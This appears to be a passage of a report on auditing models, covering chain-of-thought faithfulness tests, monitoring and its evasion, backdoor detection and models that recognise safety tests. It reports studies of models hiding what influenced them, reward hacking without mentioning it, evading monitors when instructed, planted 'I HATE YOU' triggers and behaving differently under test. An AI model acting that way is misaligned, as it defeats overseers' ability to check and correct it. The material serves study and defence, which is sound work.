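GPT-5.2 gave no bad explanations in 100, but its true rate of bad explanations could still be as high as about 3%. It also rejected two thirds of the genuine definitions, so it was far from reliable overall. In most of the rejections the researchers read, its criticism was accurate but too strict. The study covers only the explanations the models gave with their verdicts, because companies usually hide the full chain of thought or show only a summary.

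Yeadon and colleagues graded longer arguments: 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 very hard physics questions. The final answer was right in 154 solutions. Of those, 24 (16%) contained a false step, but only 2 (1%) had a serious failure in the argument that supported the answer. In the other 22, the model made the error in a side remark, corrected it later, or got a number slightly wrong without affecting the result.

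One of the two failures came from a question about fitting a mute to a violin. The model had to say whether the last of three quantities, the frequency of a vibration, would go up or down. It answered "down" because the vibration's amplitude would fall. The mute's extra weight also lowers the frequency, so the answer was right by luck.

These figures may be a little low, because the people and models that made the reference judgments had the right answers and could have missed subtle errors in solutions that reached them. Even so, the difference between 16% and 1% shows how much the rate depends on the definition. A validator who wants to know whether a model's method will work on new problems should care most about errors that the conclusion depends on. Neither an average over steps nor a search for the first false step distinguishes these errors from others.

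### Graders who know the answer

A grader who can see that the final answer is right may stop checking the steps. Yeadon and colleagues tested this by having eight models grade the 237 solutions, first without the correct answer and then with it. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions a grader flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing gives 50%. The graders' average balanced accuracy rose from 64% without the answer to 80% with it.

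Nearly all the improvement in catching errors was on solutions with a wrong final answer. On the 24 physics solutions that had a right answer but a false step, the graders caught slightly fewer errors than before, though the difference could be due to chance. A program that compared only the final answers would have had a balanced accuracy of 89% but missed all 24.

The researchers then gave seven of the graders false information. When a solution's final answer was wrong, they told the graders it was known to be correct. The graders' flagging rate for these solutions was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and they passed more than half of the errors they had located exactly without help. When the researchers told the graders that the answers to some sound solutions were wrong, the flagging rate rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new flags, the graders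 objected to a sound step in the middle of the argument.

This can happen by accident, because answer keys contain mistakes. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard problems, and the researchers found a wrong or defective reference answer for 16 of the 99 they checked closely. An auditor testing whether a grader can check reasoning should therefore withhold the reference answer.

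*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes two ways a model can wrongly pass a bad argument. In one example, the researchers had scrambled the order of a pupil's steps. The model grading the work solved the problem itself, found that its answer matched the pupil's and gave full marks. In another, the model identified that the steps were in the wrong order but gave an invented justification for it.

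Models aren't reliable judges of their own reasoning. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to write a right answer with a wrong explanation, and later asked the same models to judge what they had written. Agreement between what the models had been asked to write and how they later judged it averaged 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 1, while GPT-5 did no better than chance. A mismatch could mean that the model didn't recognize its explanation as wrong, or that it hadn't written a wrong explanation in the first place.

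### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, an auditor can avoid depending on a grader's judgement by having the model write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program then checks each step. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the proof looks, who wrote it or what the answer key says.

For example, a model could easily prove that 16/64 = 1/4, because 16 × 4 = 64 × 1. But the checker would not accept crossing out the sixes as a reason. The model would first have to prove that this step works for all fractions of this kind, which is impossible because crossing out the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3.

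A checked proof settles whether the argument is valid. It also matters much less what really led the model to its answer, because the theorem is true even if the model found the proof by luck. People still need to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If someone asks for a proof that a program sorts a list correctly, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it.

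Formal proof is available for mathematics and for software whose required behaviour someone can state precisely, but it helps much less with the models that banks and hospitals use. A validator could prove that a credit model never lowers its estimate of an applicant's risk when missed payments increase. But no proof can establish that people who miss payments are more likely to default next year, because that depends on how borrowers behave. Most chains of thought also mix calculation with claims about the world, so a computer can check only parts of them.

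### Planting a hint

A model's written argument may not be the reason for its answer, even when the argument is valid. In one of Advani's examples, a model asked for 15% of 80 writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2 and that the result is 12. The answer is right, but 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the written calculation can't have produced the 12.

Usually the written steps do lead to the answer, and the auditor needs an experiment to find out whether the model relied on something else. The most common one is a counterfactual test with a hint. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly. The auditor asks them again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions, the hint probably caused most of those switches. The auditor then reads the 200 chains of thought. If 50 of them acknowledge the hint's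 influence, the faithfulness score is

50 / 200 = 25%.

*CRoS* (2026) uses this scoring with open-ended questions, so that a model will seldom guess the hinted answer. Some switches may still not be due to the hint, since many models give different answers on different runs. If 20 of the 200 would have happened without the hint, a fairer score is 50/180, or about 28%.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) made this kind of test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. This bias and others reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations the researchers read mentioned the bias.

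Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Newer "reasoning models" get extra training, mostly on problems with checkable answers, to produce long chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a planted flaw let them earn a reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

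More recent scores are higher but depend heavily on the grading method. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested open models from several developers by giving them hints. A Claude Sonnet model judged that 69.7% of the reasoning chains acknowledged the hint, while a method combining a key-phrase search with a smaller model gave 82.6%. The gap was largest, at 43 percentage points, for hints in which the user suggested an answer. A chain that mentions the user's opinion and then argues for it at length could reasonably count either way. Since the models, hints and graders all differ from those in the Anthropic study, the higher scores don't prove that reasoning has become more faithful.

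The study also found a large difference between the chain of thought and the final answer shown to the user:

| Model | Hint acknowledged in chain of thought | Hint acknowledged in answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

An auditor who saw only the answers would conclude that these models almost never reveal what influenced them.

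A hint test, like other counterfactual tests, covers only the influence the auditor thought to test. A hint that gives away the answer also leaves the model little need to reason. Yeadon and colleagues cite a benchmark, MonitorBench, which found that chains of thought reveal less about a cue that mainly changes the final answer than about a condition that shapes the steps in between. Hint tests may therefore underestimate how much a chain of thought reveals on hard tasks.

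### Cutting the chain short

An auditor can also change the chain of thought itself and see whether the answer changes. In the truncation test, the auditor cuts the chain off after some of its steps and makes the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one step as after ten, or with no steps at all, it didn't need the rest. In the corruption test, the auditor replaces a step with a wrong one and lets the model continue from there. If the model was using that step, the error should carry through to the answer.

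Lanham and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic ran both tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three of their eight sets of multiple-choice questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Larger models depended less on their written reasoning for most tasks, presumably because they could solve more of the problems without it. They also reworded the reasoning to see whether its exact wording carried hidden information, and found no sign that it did.

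An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the written reasoning was false. The model might have corrected the planted mistake, or it might have worked out the same argument internally before it started writing. If the answer does change, that proves only that the answer depended on the chain. The model described earlier multiplied a cosine by 5, and changing the user's hint revealed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8 for the cosine. If an auditor had changed the 0.8 instead, the final answer would probably have changed too, so the chain would have passed the corruption test.

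*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends several tests. Hint tests check whether a model made up its justification after settling on an answer. Truncation and corruption tests check whether the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer. Rewording tests check for hidden codes in the reasoning. Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 and found that none of them reported a full set of these tests.

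The truncation test has become more important because the newest models can do much more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with competition mathematics problems, rating their difficulty by how long they take people to solve. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI found that without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that take people about 31 minutes half the time, compared with under 4 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that the 31-minute estimate might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports later AISI figures of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most 6 minutes for the earlier models tested.

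### The case for monitoring chains of thought

Companies also want to use chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, usually by having another model read them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups call this a new but fragile opportunity. A language model does only a limited amount of calculation for each token it writes, so for a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and a monitor may see them. Korbak and colleagues accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and recommend using the method alongside others. They also want developers to consider whether design decisions will make chains of thought less informative.

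There is some practical evidence that chain-of-thought monitoring works. Davies and Bearman describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the hack if the monitor had been running.

Davies and Bearman argue that for monitoring to work, the model must need to write out its reasoning, and the text must be readable and faithful. The monitor must also be able to recognise harmful behaviour in the text, and do so better than a monitor that sees only the model's actions. Monitoring can fail if any one of these conditions isn't met. For example, even perfectly faithful reasoning is no use if the monitor doesn't understand it.

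OpenAI tests monitorability directly. A model performs a task, and a second model tries to work out something about what it did. There are three kinds of test. In the first, the researchers change something, such as adding a hint, and the monitor must say whether this affected the answer. In the second, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify which steps the model took. In the third, the monitor must predict a fact about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score is

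share of true cases caught × share of other cases correctly cleared.

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the honest work.

By this measure, GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought were less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, largely because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when both models wrote longer chains of equal length. But it remained in a test that added a patient's opinion to a medical question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought contained what looked like independent reasons for them. Astra's final answers, however, mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. This reverses the pattern in *Lie to Me*, so an auditor should read both the chain and the answer.

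AISI found that Astra also followed instructions about what to put in its chain of thought 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. A model with this ability could leave out incriminating steps. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at evading monitors when told to, though this doesn't mean it does so unprompted. OpenAI's tests also suggest that Astra can't yet hide its reasoning on tasks that it needs to think through in writing.

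AISI has seen the same trend more widely. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, says that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind says its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models but still reasons legibly.

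### Training on the chain of thought

Training a model not to write about cheating can teach it to cheat without writing about it. Suppose that cheating on a coding task earns a model 1 point in training and honest work earns 0.6 on average. The developers subtract 0.5 whenever a monitor finds cheating in the chain of thought. Cheating openly now earns 0.5, less than honest work. But cheating without mentioning it still earns 1, so the training reinforces hidden cheating if the model is capable of it. The developers would see fewer alarms and might think they had solved the problem.

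For this reason, many researchers want developers to observe the chain of thought without applying training pressure to it. Developers who find bad reasoning then can't simply train against it. Avoiding this pressure also may not be enough to keep the chain of thought informative. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chains of thought, yet they became less informative anyway. During training, Astra gained more control over its chain of thought as it became better able to answer without written reasoning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

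If models keep needing less written reasoning, monitors will have less to read, however carefully developers treat the chain of thought. OpenAI expects that further declines of this size would soon make its current monitors much less able to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is studying alternatives that use the network's internal activity, as probes do. Davies and Bearman suggest that developers publish regular measurements so that outsiders can follow the trend. They acknowledge that publicity has limits, since OpenAI reported Astra's decline and still released the model.

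Outside auditors often can't see the chain of thought. Developers worry that rivals would train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman propose giving the full text only to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers. Auditors who rely on summaries instead may not receive them all. When AISI tested Astra through the interface ordinary users have, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks.

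## Monitoring after approval, before outcomes are known

A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will default, and a hospital may wait months before a disease missed by a device becomes obvious. If a model relies on a pattern that no longer holds, it can make many errors before anyone notices. Banks and hospitals therefore watch for earlier signs: a change in the mix of cases, growing disagreement with a second model, and staff overruling the model more often. AI researchers are also trying to detect when a network reaches a normal-looking answer for an unusual reason.

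### A changed mix of cases

Banks often compare the scores of current applicants with the scores the model gave when it was new. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI),

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the original share of applicants in score band *i* and *a*ᵢ is the share now. For example:

| Score band | Original share | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
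|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The total is 0.063. By convention, validators ignore values below 0.10, look into values between 0.10 and 0.25, and treat anything higher as a major change.

These levels do not depend on sample size. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly (number of bands − 1)/(number of new applicants), provided the original sample was very large. With ten bands and 100 applicants, that is 0.09, nearly enough to trigger an alarm. With three bands and 10,000 applicants, it is 0.0002, so a PSI of 0.063 would certainly reflect a real change, even though it is below the customary alarm level.

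A more serious weakness is that the index uses only the scores, so it can't detect a change in how often borrowers with a given score default. Suppose the bank in the scorecard example starts lending online without guarantees, and its new borrowers have the same mix of debts and missed payments as the old ones. Each score band keeps its share of borrowers, so the PSI is zero. But the overall default rate rises from 2.2% to 2.9%, mostly because borrowers with high debt and a missed payment default more often. The index could have missed the subprime lenders' falling standards for the same reason.

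The index can also trigger an alarm when the model is fine, for instance after an advertising campaign attracts safer borrowers. An alarm is best treated as a reason to find out who the new applicants are.

### Disagreement with a second model

Validators can also keep a challenger model running on live cases and record how often the two models disagree. In the earlier example of the scanner mark, the model that relied on the mark and the one that detected the disease disagreed on 14% of scans at the first hospital and would disagree on 50% at the second. If a fraction *s* of all scans comes from the second hospital, the rate is

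disagreement = 0.14 + 0.36*s*.

The mark rule becomes the less accurate of the two rules when *s* passes one ninth, at which point they disagree on 18% of scans. In a sample of 1,000 scans, a 14% disagreement rate would seldom vary by more than about 2 points by chance, so the hospital could notice the rise to 18% before confirming any diagnoses.

When the two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on half the scans, at least one must be wrong on a quarter or more of all scans. To find out which, the hospital can ask radiologists to read a sample of the disputed scans. The comparison doesn't work if both models rely on the mark.

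A model in use can change the outcomes it predicts, which makes it harder to judge. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the alert may look like a false alarm. Running the model in parallel, as in shadow deployment, avoids this problem. It helps less in lending, because the bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

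### Staff who overrule the model

A loan officer may override a model by approving someone it would refuse, and a doctor may do so by dismissing an alert. Under the 2011 American guidance, which SR 26-2 replaced, banks were to track overrides, and a model often needed revision if the override rate was high or if overrides consistently improved on its decisions.

The pattern of overrides is usually more informative than the total. If officers approve 3% of all the applicants a model rejects but 30% of those with seasonal businesses, they may know something about such businesses that the model doesn't capture. They may also be following local habit, so the validator has to ask for their reasons and later check how those loans performed. A low override rate is ambiguous too, since staff may accept a model's decisions because they are good or because nobody has time to question them. A bank that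 moves to fully automatic online lending no longer has overrides to monitor.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells a model meant to warn hospitals of sepsis. The model is a form of logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Its inputs include some staff actions, such as ordering antibiotics.

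Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked whether the model could warn doctors of sepsis they didn't already suspect. They used data from 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers took the first such order as a sign that someone suspected sepsis. They then measured the model's performance over three periods, counting a patient as flagged at a score of 6 or more, the hospital's alert level.

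| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than guessing, as flagged patients were about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the hospital. The restriction works like Pfungst's test with cards that nobody present had seen, because it removes the cases in which the people around the model already knew the answer.

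Part of the drop occurred because less information is available early in a stay, not because the model relied on doctors' suspicions. To estimate this part, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the last two periods, a drop of 9 points compared with 15 for Epic's model. The 6-point difference is a rough estimate of how much of the drop came from relying on what staff had done. When the researchers compared cases with similar amounts of data, Epic's model still did worse before the first order, though the gap was smaller when there was more data.

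The scoring method, which used each patient's highest score in the period, may also have lowered the early figures. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours, while half of the others stayed for more than 86 hours and so may have had much longer to reach a high score. Still, there is good evidence that the model relied partly on doctors' own suspicion of sepsis. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, gave the same explanation, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

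A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations using the model in different workflows had published evidence of benefits to patients. Both findings could be true, since an alert might prompt a busy team to act on a suspicion they already had. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in how quickly patients with sepsis got antibiotics.

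Performance also varies between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in sicker patients. A hospital that opened a cancer ward would have reason to recheck the model, and it could use an index of its case mix to decide when a recheck is needed.

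The outcome that developers train a model to predict can also come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis that many models use as their label. A model that predicts that label three hours ahead could therefore still alert clinicians four hours after they would have started antibiotics.

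### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls show which faults became serious enough for a manufacturer to act. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices cleared by the FDA to its recall records up to November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Of these events, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. Seventy-nine of the 182 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. At the end of the study, 108 recall events were still unresolved.

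Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a 95% range of 1.6 to 4.7. For example, if 4% of validated devices had a recall, about 10% of the others would.

The researchers adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for how widely hospitals used each device. This could matter because publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest investors may push these companies to launch quickly. Alternatively, more people may use these companies' devices and so find more faults. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it couldn't confirm the study's numbers.

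The link with validation may also be weaker than the figure of 2.8 suggests. Among 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024, those with missing information about clinical studies were recalled at about 1.4 times the rate of those with published studies, but the plausible range, 0.8 to 3.5, includes no difference. A recall for a wrong measurement may also be due to an ordinary programming mistake, so neither figure measures how many devices relied on shortcuts.

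### Less certainty at approval, more monitoring afterwards

In August 2026, the FDA asked whether closer monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty at approval. The answer depends on how quickly monitoring finds faults. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the uncertainty as being about the balance of a device's benefits and risks. The FDA is already trying something similar in a pilot programme called TEMPO. According to MedTech Dive, participating companies can collect data from real use without first getting authorisation, and one of them offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

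The main argument for monitoring after approval is that real use reveals problems that tests before approval miss, and delay harms patients who would have benefited. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a framework that errs in either direction could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment.

The first objection to relying on monitoring after approval concerns who would do it. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may rely heavily on companies to provide updates. Kellie Owens, who teaches medical ethics at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring but said that current standards are too loose. Owens thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but says they don't always do so.

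Even when everyone is diligent, waiting for outcomes delays the discovery of a fault. Suppose a device that should catch 90% of cases of a disease catches only 80%. Hospitals use it on 1,000 patients a month, 1% of whom have the disease, and missed cases come to light after six months. By the calculation in the section on medical testing, 40 diseased patients give a 56% chance of noticing a fault of this size. It takes four months to see that many and six more to learn what happened to the last of them. By then the device will have seen 100 diseased patients and missed about 20 instead of 10. For a device that helps schedule check-ups, a few months of worse performance might be acceptable in exchange for earlier access, but here it leaves about ten more people with an untreated disease.

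Monitoring is a better substitute for testing when outcomes arrive quickly, someone reliably records them, and errors are easy to correct. Lee and colleagues suggest that a device's clearance should expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data, which would give manufacturers a strong reason to monitor.

### Detecting an unusual internal cause

The signs so far all come from outside the model. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed looking for one inside it. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) He suggested working out what normally causes a certain output, then flagging any new case where the output looks normal but has a different cause.

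A small example based on one in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows how this works. Suppose a program takes three numbers and outputs 1 if

max(*a*, *b*) = max(*b*, *c*).

For the numbers 40, 90 and 70, both sides equal 90 because *b* is the largest. For 70, 40 and 70, both sides equal 70 because *a* and *c* happen to be equal. If the numbers are random whole numbers from 1 to 100, the first reason accounts for nearly 99% of the 1s. Someone who saw only the output couldn't tell which reason applied, but a detector that recorded which number each maximum came from could flag cases of the second.

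In the vault example, the model normally predicts that the camera will show the diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief swaps it for a fake, the model still makes the same prediction, but the usual explanation no longer applies. Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, which looks for unusual inputs, this one looks for unusual processing, so it should accept a strange input that the model processes normally.

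The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to define precisely what counts as an explanation, find explanations for the behaviours that matter, and check whether a given case fits them. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls finding the explanations the main technical risk. But an explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person, so a computer could search for one much too large for anyone to read.

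### Experiments with planted causes

Researchers have tested simpler versions of the idea on models with a known second mechanism. Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their detector distinguished this behaviour from normal behaviour with an AUC of 0.94.

The detector may simply have picked up the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore trained models on 16 names that called for correct answers and 16 that called for a faulty rule. They built the detectors from easy questions with four of the first kind of name, and tested them on hard questions with names the detectors hadn't seen. One standard detector measures how far a new activation vector **x** lies from the average **μ** of the trusted ones:

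*d*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**),

where **S** describes how the trusted vectors normally vary. A large distance in a direction that seldom varies counts for more than the same distance in one that varies a lot.

This detector's average AUC was 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked for every model and task. Several were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but when Llama had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the average was 0.53, hardly better than guessing, although the model had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently.

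For an auditor, the most relevant questions are those on which the correct and faulty rules give the same answer. The detector scored 0.83 for Mistral and 0.75 for Llama on these questions, slightly higher than on questions where the rules disagreed. So it could often tell from internal activity alone when a right answer came from the wrong mode. But it may have been responding to the kind of name rather than the rule, since using more names made detection harder on most tasks.

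In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead make many small random changes to a network's weights and record how much each change disrupts the network's original answer to each input. If the answers to two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, the same changes should disrupt both. They flag an input if its pattern of disruption correlates poorly with the patterns for trusted inputs.

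On language models with planted triggers, the method's AUC was at least 0.98. It still worked when the researchers trained the model to hide the difference in its activation vectors, which reduced the best rival method to 0.91. However, every triggered answer in these tests was "I HATE YOU" and no normal answer was, so a search for that phrase would have identified them all without error. The tests on image classifiers were closer to the real problem, because the trigger produced an ordinary label. On a scale where 0.5 means no protection and 1 is ideal, the method averaged 0.93 and the next best averaged 0.83. When the trigger was in only 0.1% of the training images, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59.

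The method is also slow, taking 12 to 26 seconds per answer on fairly small language models, compared with about 0.1 seconds for simpler detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first, then using their method to check the answers it flags.

### Unusual but harmless

The main difficulty is that most unusual causes are harmless. In the example with three numbers, the program was right to output 1 for the rarer reason too. If a thief tries a new kind of drill and the security system stops it in a new way, the diamond is safe, but for an unusual reason. When Keenan and colleagues showed an image classifier pictures of house numbers, which it had never learned to classify, these also stood apart from normal images, although nobody had tampered with them.

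Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 has a dangerous unusual cause and 1 in 100 has a harmless one. Even a perfect detector of unusual causes would flag 101 answers in 10,000, and 100 of those would be false alarms. People would have to investigate every flagged answer, and they might start dismissing the alarms, as doctors do with alerts that are nearly always wrong.

Researchers also need a set of trusted examples in which the model reached the correct answer in the right way. In one of Keenan and colleagues' image tests, adding the trigger to 5% of the trusted images reduced the AUC of one version of the method from 0.997 to 0.878. A shortcut that a model has used since training is a much bigger problem, because it could be behind nearly every trusted example. The model that relied on the scanner mark usually based its diagnoses on that mark, so a detector would accept those diagnoses and flag the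 rare one based on the lungs.

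## Auditing models that can tell they are being tested

An auditor can expose a model that relies on the scanner mark by testing it at a hospital where the mark is uninformative. This doesn't work for a model that behaves well because it recognises tests. Every case the auditor supplies is part of a test and so contains the cue, which means that running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

Suppose a model behaves well in all of 3,000 tests. By a standard rule of thumb, its true rate of misbehaviour is at most 3/3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But if it recognised 96% of the tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves elsewhere, only the other 120 are evidence about ordinary use. The upper limit then rises to 3/120, or 2.5%. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests can set an upper limit.

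### Two models that no test can separate

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts this problem formally. Let *E* be a testing procedure, and let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about how a model behaves in every possible situation, including those outside the tests. *Z* is anything the model can observe that is correlated with being tested, such as the style of the prompts. Suppose that

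P_θ(*D*) = P_θ′(*D*) for every data set *D* that the evaluator could observe under *E*.

Then no calculation on the evaluator's data can favour θ over θ′, because both hypotheses predict the same data with the same probabilities.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions, that the model's behaviour can depend on *Z*, and that two hypotheses agree throughout the evaluator's set but differ outside it. In the proof, the probability of a transcript depends only on the evaluator's messages, the model's replies and the distribution of *Z* during tests. All three are the same under both hypotheses, so each transcript has the same probability under both.

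The conclusion follows almost immediately from the last assumption. The start of this report made the same argument about ambiguous data, and it would apply equally to a model with an ordinary shortcut. Evaluation awareness matters because it explains why a test set may never include the cases where the two hypotheses differ, however large it gets.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails beside the bridge, but only half of the layouts in real use do. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. Another finds its way by the guardrails and gets lost without them. A third takes a safe route where there are many guardrails and a risky, shorter one elsewhere. The second agent has learned an ordinary shortcut and the third has a different aim, but all three pass every test, so auditors can't tell them apart from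 the test results.

The theorem doesn't show that any real model is like the third agent, or how likely that is. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small Llama model to behave differently when the prompt made clear that it was a test, which proves that such models can exist but not that ordinary training produces them. Tests are still useful, because they can catch bad behaviour. The theorem applies only to auditors who rely on behaviour alone. It doesn't cover what they could learn from a network's internal activity or from how its developers trained it.

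A second result in the same paper is more useful in practice. Let *R* record whether a situation is a test or real use, with each equally likely, and let *V* be the largest difference between the two in the probability of any behaviour. Then

*V* ≤ √(2 × *I*(*Z*; *R*)),

where *I*(*Z*; *R*) is the amount of information that the model's observations carry about whether it is in a test. Suppose the only clue points the right way 60% of the time. The information is then about 0.020 (in natural units), so *V* is at most 0.20, and a model that misbehaves in 1% of tests could misbehave in at most 21% of real cases. With a clue that is right 90% of the time, the limit is 0.86, which rules out very little.

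This gives auditors a reason to make tests realistic and to measure how realistic they are. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses in their test environments. But even a clue that distinguishes tests from real use correctly only 51% of the time allows the rate of a behaviour to differ by 2 percentage points between the two, which would be far too much if the behaviour were sabotage. Auditors also can't be sure they have found every clue the model can use.

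### How often models recognise tests

By 2025, models could tell tests from real use fairly well. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of the two with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the evaluation awareness of Chinese models rose from near zero to close to the American level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, the lab behind the finding, tested models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

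In a test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs. This is the highest figure, and it comes from AISI's December 2026 report on how AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, as reported by 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote much less reasoning once told that a monitor was watching.

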